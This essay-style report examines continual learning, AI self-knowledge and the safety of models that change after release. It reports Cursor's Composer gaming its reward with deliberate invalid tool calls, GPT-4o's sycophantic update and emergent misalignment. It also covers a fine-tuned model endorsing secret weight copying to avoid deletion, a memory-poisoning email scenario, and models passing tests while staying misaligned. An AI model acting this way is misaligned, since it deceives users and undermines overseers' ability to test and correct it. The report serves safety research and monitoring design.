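For facts that a model had learned by repetition and could no longer use in any answer, about 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. Repetition may therefore teach a model to produce the latest statement whatever the question, while varied examples teach it which questions the statement answers. But repeating one sentence also changed the weights more in total than the same number of steps on varied examples, so a simpler explanation could be that varied training did less damage because it changed the model less.

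The unused facts had not disappeared completely. Teaching a fact raises the log-probability that the model gives to a sentence stating it. In 54 cases where the model later failed every question about the fact, a median of 69% of that rise remained (unrelated to the other 69%). Some forgetting may therefore be a loss of access, with part of the memory intact. Similarly, Ebbinghaus relearned his syllables faster than he had first learned them. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the models could recover the facts, and a higher probability for one sentence is much less than usable knowledge.

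The experiment also only partly supports training on a model's own answers. When the teacher had the fact in its prompt and the student learned from its own answers, the models answered 27–31% of the questions about earlier facts correctly. They scored 13% when the student learned from the teacher's answers, but ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples did best, at 46%.

Even that method damaged the model's other abilities. After it learned twenty facts, its score on an unrelated test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81% to 62%. These were small models learning facts that mostly contradicted what they already knew, which is harder than learning Maria's email handle. Still, that is a large loss for twenty facts that would fit in a short note.

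### Has the field worried about the wrong problem?

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field has overrated the problem of interference between old and new learning. Developers already train language models in stages on very different data, from web pages to conversations to RL on mathematics. Lampinen says that modern training would not work if each stage destroyed the results of the one before.

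Lampinen's explanation is partly about scale. Much of the older research used networks with only a few layers, and new training tends to disrupt earlier learning less in larger networks, especially after pretraining. One reason is that gradient steps for different tasks overlap less in wide networks. In the two-weight example, if the new input had been (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), training would have raised one weight by as much as it lowered the other, and the old output would have stayed at 2. Lampinen also cites evidence that networks often retain information about old tasks in their internal activity after their performance on those tasks has fallen, which fits the traces that O'Neill and colleagues found.

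However, Transformer reports some signs that larger language models may forget more. O'Neill and colleagues also reduced the overlap between successive adapters, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts hardly changed, at 46.7% compared with 44.4%. The overlap was already very small, so it was probably not the main cause of the remaining forgetting.

Lampinen's argument from staged training is strong for current practice, where providers choose the data, mix in older material and can repeat a stage that goes wrong. It is weaker for a model that has to learn from isolated corrections as they arrive. The twenty-fact experiment imitates this kind of learning, which users of a deployed assistant would want.

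A model that never forgot could still be a poor learner. Early training can make a network slower to learn later tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. Common techniques reduce this problem, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small. Lampinen thinks the hardest problem is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Similarly, an agent that has learned to check names in a directory should learn to check job titles more easily. Tests of forgetting can't measure this because they only check whether a model is still as good as it was.

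### What has reached products

Providers already use RL and mixtures of old and new data to build each release, and Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform adapt Gemini models with LoRA. The published results for sparse memory fine-tuning, Hope and sleep come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The clearest example of frequent updates from real use is the code editor Cursor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that the company releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and has the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward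 for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for guessing creates the same incentive when its confidence threshold is 0.25. After continual learning from users, the model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

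Cursor also updates Composer, its larger model for programming agents. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, code from Composer 1.5 was 2.28% more likely to remain in the project, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 by applying RL and further pretraining on code to the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a finished model.

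Cursor comes close to updating weights continuously from user data. But its models learn what programmers in general prefer, and a single user's correction has almost no effect.

Other companies are interested in going further. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (October 2026) described a record of an investor meeting in which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, put continual learning at the centre of its research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record, which describes a research priority, not a working system.

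### Learning from one user

Cursor gets unusually good feedback because programmers accept or reject suggestions all day, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and use billions of tokens of interactions for each update to Composer. Someone who reads meeting briefs might correct only one a week, and no correction could mean that the brief was good or that nobody read it. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but each judgment to be clearer because the user will be assessing finished work.

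Models can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. If a model updated itself separately for each user, nobody would be watching for such habits.

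Someone or something also has to decide what is worth learning. A lesson such as "check the directory" might apply to everyone, to one company or only to a single brief. Liu told Transformer that current methods still depend on people to prepare well-organized sets of training data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own examples from new experience and work out what problem they belonged to.

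Separate weights for every user would be expensive, mainly because each user's adapter would need training and then testing to make sure that it had not damaged something else. Storage is a smaller problem, since an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Cursor runs a set of tests before it releases each update and can spread the cost over all its users. An assistant with a million personal versions would need to run those tests a million times or release versions without testing them.

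Training shared weights on customers' data also raises privacy problems. The model might reveal one customer's client list to another. A provider can erase a database entry when a user asks, but it is much harder to verify that a fact has been removed from a model's weights, as the traces of unused facts in the Qwen3 models suggest.

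## Does poor self-knowledge make AI systems less safe?

An agent that has only a person's email handle can guess their name in the meeting brief, ask the user for it, or leave it out. The user then has to decide whether to check the brief or rely on it. The agent and the user both need some indication of which names are likely to be wrong.

How sure the agent should be before it guesses depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as under the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. If a question takes up one minute of the user's time and a wrong name takes up ten, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. An agent that puts its chances at 95% when they are really 75% will guess anyway, which will take up 2.5 minutes on average instead of one. If a mistake took up 1,000 minutes, the agent should ask unless it was more than 99.9% sure, and checking whether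 its 99.9% could be trusted would take many thousands of marked answers.

### Passing doubtful work to a person

Suppose an agent would make 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, but it passes the 200 tasks it is least sure of to a person, who does them all correctly. If those tasks would have contained 80 of the errors, 20 remain. If the agent's confidence is uninformative, the 200 tasks are in effect a random sample that would have contained about 20 errors, so about 80 remain.

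The table adds an intermediate case, assuming that the agent's confidence follows one bell curve for right work and another of equal width for wrong work.

| AUROC of the agent's confidence | Errors passed to the person | Errors that remain | Error rate on the other 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 42 | 58 | 7% |
| 0.92 | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |

The AUROC of 0.69 that Damani and colleagues reached by rewarding honest confidence would therefore leave more than half of the errors in place.

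If an agent passes on a fixed number of tasks, calibration makes no difference, because only the order in which it ranks them matters. Calibration matters a lot if the agent follows a rule such as "ask when you are less than 80% sure". An overconfident agent whose ratings were all above 80% would never ask, however well it ranked its tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probability estimates for individual cases were usually poorly calibrated. In many tasks the estimates were still useful for deciding when to abstain, because models were more accurate when their estimates were more extreme. Asking a model to rate its skill at a whole task from a description was less reliable.

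A less accurate agent can also be safer. If an agent makes 150 errors but passes on 120 of them, 30 remain, compared with 80 for the more accurate agent, whose confidence is uninformative. Liu and colleagues describe the same conclusion from theoretical work on joint decisions by people and AI systems.

The example is optimistic because the person may get some of the 200 tasks wrong and may get worse at them with less practice. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have contributed.

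The same article reports on RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored no higher than 758, so much of its shortfall must come from confidence in wrong answers. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Models built for medicine were among those that tried to answer nearly every case.

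### Do agents know which tasks they can do?

An agent often has to commit to a task before doing any of the work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models predict their own success at that point.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off long reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

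In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine programming tasks, one after another. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could solve about half of the tasks, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting every offer, and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the tasks it would solve. They kept earlier offers, programs and results in the context window and prompted the model to learn from its failures. They ran 512 such sequences.

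If a model accepts a share a of the tasks it can solve and a share b of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

profit = ½ × (a − b).

Suppose an overconfident model accepts 97% of the tasks it can solve and 87% of those it can't, and earns 5 cents per offer. With a stricter threshold but the same ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, it might accept 65% of the tasks it can solve and 35% of those it can't, and earn 15 cents per offer.

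Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to be more selective. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the tasks, and its profits had risen, although its AUROC had not improved. Declining tasks at random would have earned it nothing, so it must already have had some idea of which ones it would fail. GPT-4.1 had a similar experience, but its confidence and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. No model lost its overconfidence completely.

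The models did act on their estimates. For each model, a single confidence threshold accounted for nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline work. These thresholds were above 50%, which made up for some of the models' overconfidence. When the costs were explicit, control therefore worked reasonably well, and the harm came from poor monitoring. Cao and colleagues found nearly the opposite when models had to decide how long to work on a problem, so success in one kind of decision is weak evidence about another.

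The experiment also required less self-knowledge than it might seem. Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from tasks that every model they had tested solved and tasks that none of them solved, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore have scored perfectly with only a general sense of which programming tasks are hard for language models.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems and estimated their chances of success after every tool use, up to 70 times per problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would eventually solve, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail, so it separated the two groups less well late in the work than at the start. Such an agent has less and less reason to stop and ask for help, even when a task is going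 badly. Several Sonnet models judged their work much better when asked to reflect on it after finishing, which suggests that a review at the end is more useful than a running estimate. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more recent models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models predicted lower success on the harder tasks, but their predictions were still too high. This is a problem for anyone who wants to save money by giving tasks to a small model first and letting it call on a larger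 one when necessary, because the small model is worse at judging when it needs help.

### When users decide what to trust

A user usually has to infer a model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how accurately people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations. Each person estimated the chance that the model's answer was right on 40 questions.

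The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. People did trust an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". To estimate the benefit of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's calibration and sensitivity were both better in those ratings.

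But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. People agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to someone who can look up the correct answer or ask an expert.

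Steyvers and Peters argue that people without expertise are especially vulnerable because they are worse at judging how much someone else knows and may rely on superficial signs, such as an answer's length or lack of hedging. The models in these experiments are old, but Liu and colleagues report that leading models still largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully.

### Questions with no right answer

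When an agent hands off the work it doubts, the errors that remain are the ones it was most sure of, and users are unlikely to check for those. Tests using medical questions with missing or impossible answers show where some of these errors come from.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions in which "None of the above" replaced the right answer. On difficult cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers to choose from, GPT-5.2 picked "None of the above" about half the time and a wrong answer the other half. When "I don't know" replaced "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose it 25% of the time, the rate expected from random choice among four options. When the last option was "I need assistance", it chose that 20% of the time.

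A model that has correctly ruled out the other three options should not pick one of them, whatever the fourth option is called, although "I don't know" may be an odd reply in that case. The models may have learned from exams that one of the listed answers is always right. That habit does no harm in an exam, but when a patient describes their symptoms, there is no guarantee that any answer the model is considering is right.

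Guo and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as its accuracy when the right answer is present minus its rate of abstention when the right answer is absent. In several model families the deficit grew with size, because larger models were much better at finding the right answer but not at noticing when there was none.

Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, the test that Griot and colleagues had used. The small gpt-4.1-nano recognised 19% of the cases in which the right answer was missing and 26% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.5 recognised 68% and 56%, so it still treated nearly half of the unanswerable questions as answerable, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.82. A hospital that used only ordinary questions to set its rules for human review would not discover this weakness.

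### The argument for wise machines

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, think that one underlying problem, a lack of wisdom, often makes AI systems unreliable, hard to understand and unsafe. They define wisdom as the ability to handle problems that no calculation can settle, for example because values conflict or the situation is unlike anything seen before. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. They also need metacognition to decide which rule to follow, what information is missing and whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

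Part of the safety argument for self-knowledge concerns everyday failures, such as mistakes by an AI tax adviser or a surgical robot. A system that knows where it is likely to fail can take more care there. Evidence from AI agents and medicine supports this.

The other part concerns powerful systems that pursue the wrong goals. Alignment research usually aims to give AI systems goals that match people's. Johnson and colleagues object that people disagree about values, and that locking today's values into machines could hold back moral progress. They suggest aligning AI to good ways of reasoning instead, and placing it within institutions that already manage conflicts between people. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, in which a system refrains from any action that risks harm according to even one of several conflicting norms. To follow it, the system has to learn the norms and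 avoid being too sure of its own view.

It is doubtful that metacognition can do this much. Consider an agent that weighs up an action:

expected value = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

Better self-knowledge improves an agent's estimate of p, the chance of success, but doesn't change its aims, which determine what it counts as a gain or a loss. A swindler who knows exactly which frauds will succeed is more predictable than a reckless one, but also more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about misuse, since an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever it attempts something beyond its abilities.

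Asking for help has the same limitation. An agent asks when it expects to fail by its own standard. If the user's standard is different, the agent may correctly expect to meet its own and still be entirely wrong about what the user wants. Johnson and colleagues' argument is strongest when the agent is also unsure what its instructions mean. An agent that doesn't know whether "clean up the files" includes deleting old ones has a reason to ask, even if it is certain it can delete them. But it will ask only if it cares what the user meant, and self-knowledge doesn't make it care.

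Johnson and colleagues reply that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, and that wise AI might be too. This is weak evidence about machines, partly because some of the theories of wisdom they review include concern for others in the definition. They also acknowledge that an AI system may not share emotions such as shame and guilt, which they say help people keep commitments.

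They acknowledge that an attempt to build wise AI could fail, that the AI's wisdom could differ from ours in harmful ways, and that people could use it maliciously. They argue that the attempt would be riskier than stopping all AI progress, but clearly better than building ever more capable systems without trying to make them wise. That is a good reason to work on metacognition alongside alignment, but it doesn't suggest that metacognition could replace alignment.

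### Could better self-knowledge make things worse?

Better self-monitoring could also help a model recognise tests or misreport its own states.

How much poor self-knowledge matters for safety depends on the model's aims. Liu and colleagues observe that an honest model could use better self-knowledge to point out faults in its behaviour, including biases from its training, while a dishonest one could use it to conceal them. The benefits are more certain at present, because every current model makes ordinary mistakes and many people act on them. The harm requires a model that has something to hide and can hide it. That is less likely in any given case, but the consequences could be far more serious and would grow with the model's abilities.

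Barkan and colleagues think that overconfidence currently limits some of the risks from misaligned models, because a model that misjudges its abilities makes poor decisions when failure has serious consequences. They warn that calibration could improve quickly. Relying on this limit would be unwise in any case, because overconfidence also causes everyday errors that developers and their customers want to remove.

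Some of the benefit is available without improving the model's self-knowledge, because another model can often predict its mistakes about as well as it can itself. Those predictions also don't depend on the first model's honesty. This approach works well for choosing which finished briefs a person should read, but less well for catching doubts that arise midway through a long task, because an outside checker would need to follow everything the agent has seen and done. Developers who instead train the agent to report such doubts will need evidence that its reports are honest as well as accurate, and good calibration on ordinary questions cannot provide that evidence.

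## Would models that keep learning be harder to keep safe?

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside testers check how the model behaves. For example, they ask it for help with a cyberattack to see whether it refuses. The results stay useful after release because the weights are fixed, so users get the model the testers examined. If the weights changed during use, the results would apply to an earlier version of the model.

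The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. In testing, it refuses to write malicious software. After release, some programmers object to its refusals and say they work in security, and 99 out of 100 of them are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant will learn to give way when someone objects, and it will write malicious software for the one who is lying. The result of the refusal test is then out of date, although nobody set out to weaken the model.

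The same assistant could learn how to exploit software flaws from honest security researchers, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. It could also lose its safety training through ordinary forgetting, because that training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from June 2026, safety work currently has a "last-mover advantage" because developers can do safety training and testing after the model has acquired its abilities, and the weights don't change afterwards. A model that learned during use would keep training after the safety work was finished. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text would also protect less, because the model could learn the material later. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder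 to detect than a complete set of training examples. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* also warns that many alignment methods assume a single static model.

### Behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed

Fixed weights guarantee less than this argument suggests, because a model's behaviour also depends on its context, and testers can try only a tiny share of possible contexts. An agent that has worked for a company for six months may load notes that no tester has seen. If one of those notes wrongly describes the directory as unreliable, the agent may stop checking names, just as it might after a bad change to its weights.

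Fixed weights do make such a failure easier to study and undo. An investigator who has saved the context can rerun the same model on it, and removing the notes restores the system that the testers examined.

The June essay therefore treats the danger as a matter of degree, depending mainly on how far updates can move a system from the version developers tested and on whether people can read what the system has learned. Under the broader definitions of continual learning, today's note-keeping agents are already continual learners, though they differ in how efficiently they learn and how much they forget. They are already difficult to test properly, because testers can write artificial notes but would struggle to imitate months of notes in which each entry depends on earlier events.

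### An update that flattered its users

The best-documented case from a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging impulsive actions.

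OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. To see how this could happen, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w in the total, the scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w.

Training favours the honest reply when w is below 0.2 and the flattering one when it is above 0.2. A small change in the weighting can therefore reverse what the model learns.

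The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

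This was a planned release with a fault that the tests missed, not a model that drifted away from its test results. But the episode resembles learning in deployment because part of the reward came from users' reactions, and it shows that such a reward can encourage bad behaviour while the usual measures look good. Updates every few hours would leave expert testers even less time to notice a fault. OpenAI recovered quickly partly because it had one earlier version to restore for everyone, which it would not have if each user's copy had learned separately.

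Memory stored outside the weights may also have contributed. OpenAI saw that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to make it write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, for example by suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

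*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people flawed code without telling them. A model that learned from deployment would also see plenty of flawed code, but most of it would be flawed by accident, not selected for its flaws as the 6,000 training examples were.

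The effect also depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. With the original data, 40 safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned during the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A developer relying on the first result would have greatly overestimated how easy the problem was to repair.

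Rao and colleagues also tested the trained model on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, which gave no strong sign of the misalignment. The model's main fault was giving harmful answers to harmless questions. Retesting a model after every update would not catch this unless the tests included harmless questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments and became misaligned on six tests, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Cursor's Composer also gamed the reward it got from real use, though that alone is not evidence of wider misalignment.

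Most work that a deployed model could learn from is neither malicious nor likely to encourage cheating. The best evidence on this ordinary case comes from *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), which measured 15 aspects of alignment as models learned new tasks. Safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most vulnerable. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest and fastest-growing changes. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks caused much smaller ones, which fits the earlier evidence that it usually changes a model less.

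### Learning one new fact

New knowledge can change a model's behaviour even when the training data contains no examples of bad behaviour. In one small experiment, a researcher invented a 2027 report in which a group of universities concludes that advanced AI agents are moral persons. The researcher then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 artificial documents that treated the report as real. Afterwards, the model answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user and complained of degrading, unpaid work. The share of answers more sympathetic to the AI than to the human rose from almost nothing to 38%.

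Results were mixed in longer conversations where another model played the user. In a scenario about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. In five other scenarios, including one in which it faced being shut down and replaced, it behaved much like the original model. In a seventh, it began inventing tool calls, which had little to do with the new belief. Each scenario had at most five conversations per model, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

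A model that keeps learning may keep its values but change its view of whom they cover. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns of this kind of "ontology shift", in which learning changes what a model counts as a person, a deception or a harm. A model trained to protect people could then behave differently, even if it had forgotten none of that training.

However, putting the invented report in the prompt had a larger effect on the bitcoin questions than fine-tuning did. The experiment therefore shows that new information can change behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that storing it in weights is more dangerous than putting it in the prompt. A deployed model would also rarely encounter thousands of documents that all support one false claim, unless someone had planted them.

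### Memory in files and memory in weights

The stronger reason to worry about weights is that mistakes and private data are harder to find and remove from them than from files. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights, a task the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares to brain surgery.

| | Notes and databases | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read entries stored as text | Researchers have only partial methods |
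| Deletion | Remove the entry and anything derived from it | No reliable way to remove one lesson |
| Correction | Edit the entry | Train again and check for side effects |
| Privacy | Access rules can limit who retrieves an entry | The model may reveal memorised text to any user |
| Planted falsehoods | One entry can take effect at once, but people can trace it | One example usually has little effect, but a successful attack is hard to trace |

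Files are safer only if someone manages them. Suppose an outsider emails the agent that prepares meeting briefs, claiming that Maria Kovac's new assistant should receive a copy of every brief. If the agent saves this as a note, it may send confidential briefs to the outsider in every later session. A rule that incoming email cannot authorise new recipients would prevent this. If the agent also recorded the source of each note, the company could find every note based on that sender's emails.

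*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends treating an agent's memory as a governed data store, with rules set in advance for what the agent may save, which tasks may retrieve it, how long it stays and how to delete it. Companies should also test whether attackers can extract private entries, because researchers have already extracted data from both agents' memories and models' weights. The paper also suggests putting new information into external memory first and training on it only after it has proved stable. That gives people time to catch the false note about Maria's assistant before it affects the weights.

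*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes two further weaknesses of external memory. Some designs store a network's internal activations instead of text, and people may be unable to read the activations. Text is easy to read but easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few text files, an agent trying to reproduce itself could start a new agent from those files without stealing any weights.

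### A sudden jump, and many copies

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche argues that there may not be plenty of time to prepare, even though the published methods for adding lasting knowledge to weights mostly come from small models. An overhang is unused potential that one missing piece could release. Here the missing piece would be a good way of moving lessons from context into weights, which could suddenly make models much more capable. Knoche compares this to the jump in late 2024, when reinforcement learning produced models that reason at length. The poorly understood effects on alignment would then arrive just as models became substantially more powerful.

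GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 lend this some support. They improved greatly when the harness preserved the model's state between calls, so better memory can reveal abilities a model already has. But that improvement needed no change to the weights, so better harnesses may keep reducing the overhang gradually, leaving less for a breakthrough to release.

One reply to Knoche's essay argues that the main obstacle is a lack of suitable training data. Books and web pages contain few examples of an agent that fails, gets feedback and improves, so a model trained on them may not learn to learn from its own work. Another reply points out that nobody knows how much continual learning would break the assumptions behind current safety methods.

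Many copies of a model could also pool what they learn by loading the same notes or sharing weight updates. If 10,000 agents shared a memory, each could learn from the others' mistakes, but one false lesson could reach all of them. They might then fail in the same way at the same time, and having one agent check another would be less useful.

According to the June essay, aims could spread in this way as well as facts. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to leave notes encouraging other copies to want it too, while other agents have no similar reason to promote their own values. A shared memory might therefore favour the more dangerous agent. The evidence so far is indirect. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to share prompts that recreate them, but people had to pass the prompts on.

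### The case for letting models learn

A model that never changes can also become less safe, because the world around it changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should keep learning after release if it cannot master its environment in advance and still receives a measurable reward. They cite a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021, which learns from the outcome of each match between a driver and a passenger. It brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened pickup times. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested the system extensively before using it worldwide.

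What counts as safe behaviour can change too. Chen and colleagues point out that new laws, changing norms and newly discovered faults require corrections, and that repeating the whole alignment process for each one is impractical. They describe continual alignment as training on current preferences while penalising departures from behaviour that developers already approved.

If a company found that its agent misunderstood a new kind of request, it could train the agent within days to handle such requests, instead of waiting for the next major release. The June essay suggests this training could be more robust than adding an instruction to the prompt. Lasting memory could also help people supervise agents, since monitors could read what an agent had chosen to remember. An honest agent with a record of its past actions could explain them better than one that had lost the relevant context.

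Whether faster learning makes a system safer depends on what the feedback measures. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were as easy to count as Lyft's completed rides, but the ratings rewarded flattery. Learning quickly from such ratings corrects the faults users dislike but can strengthen the ones they enjoy. According to the June essay, methods that are good at adding skills may also not be equally good at correcting alignment.

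### Safeguards and their costs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the tested version, and retesting it automatically if it drifts further. It also proposes logging what the model has learned, certifying it continuously, and separating the parts that implement safe behaviour from the parts that learn. None of these measures is fully developed, and the separation is especially hard in current models, which use the same weights for both.

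Abbas and colleagues suggest a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions:

D = P(version t and version t + 1 choose different outcomes).

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining or asking a person. If the outcome changes for 3 of 1,000 test requests, D is 0.3%, and people can inspect those three cases. D doesn't count a change from one answer to a worse one, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the answers separately.

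Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model is updated every five hours, as Composer can be, and each update changes 0.1% of outcomes. After 30 days, or 144 updates, as many as 14.4% of outcomes could differ from the original model's. Developers should therefore also compare each version with the last one they tested thoroughly.

Thorough testing takes many trials when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a harmful action occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, testers need about 30,000 representative trials without a failure. Repeating this for all 144 updates would take about 4.3 million trials. A model that is still learning may also learn how to pass the tests. Developers can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the learning model's training data.

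Some proposed methods aim to prevent harmful drift instead of detecting it later. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sets a limit on how much a model's alignment may deteriorate over a series of updates. Enforcing that limit directly would take a lot of computation, so the method filters out the training examples that contribute most to the drift. Researchers could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each update. This could take less work than asking the model thousands of questions, but they do not yet have mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns.

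After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. That protects against a misleading reward, but it relies on human judgment, which is hard to apply to several releases a day.

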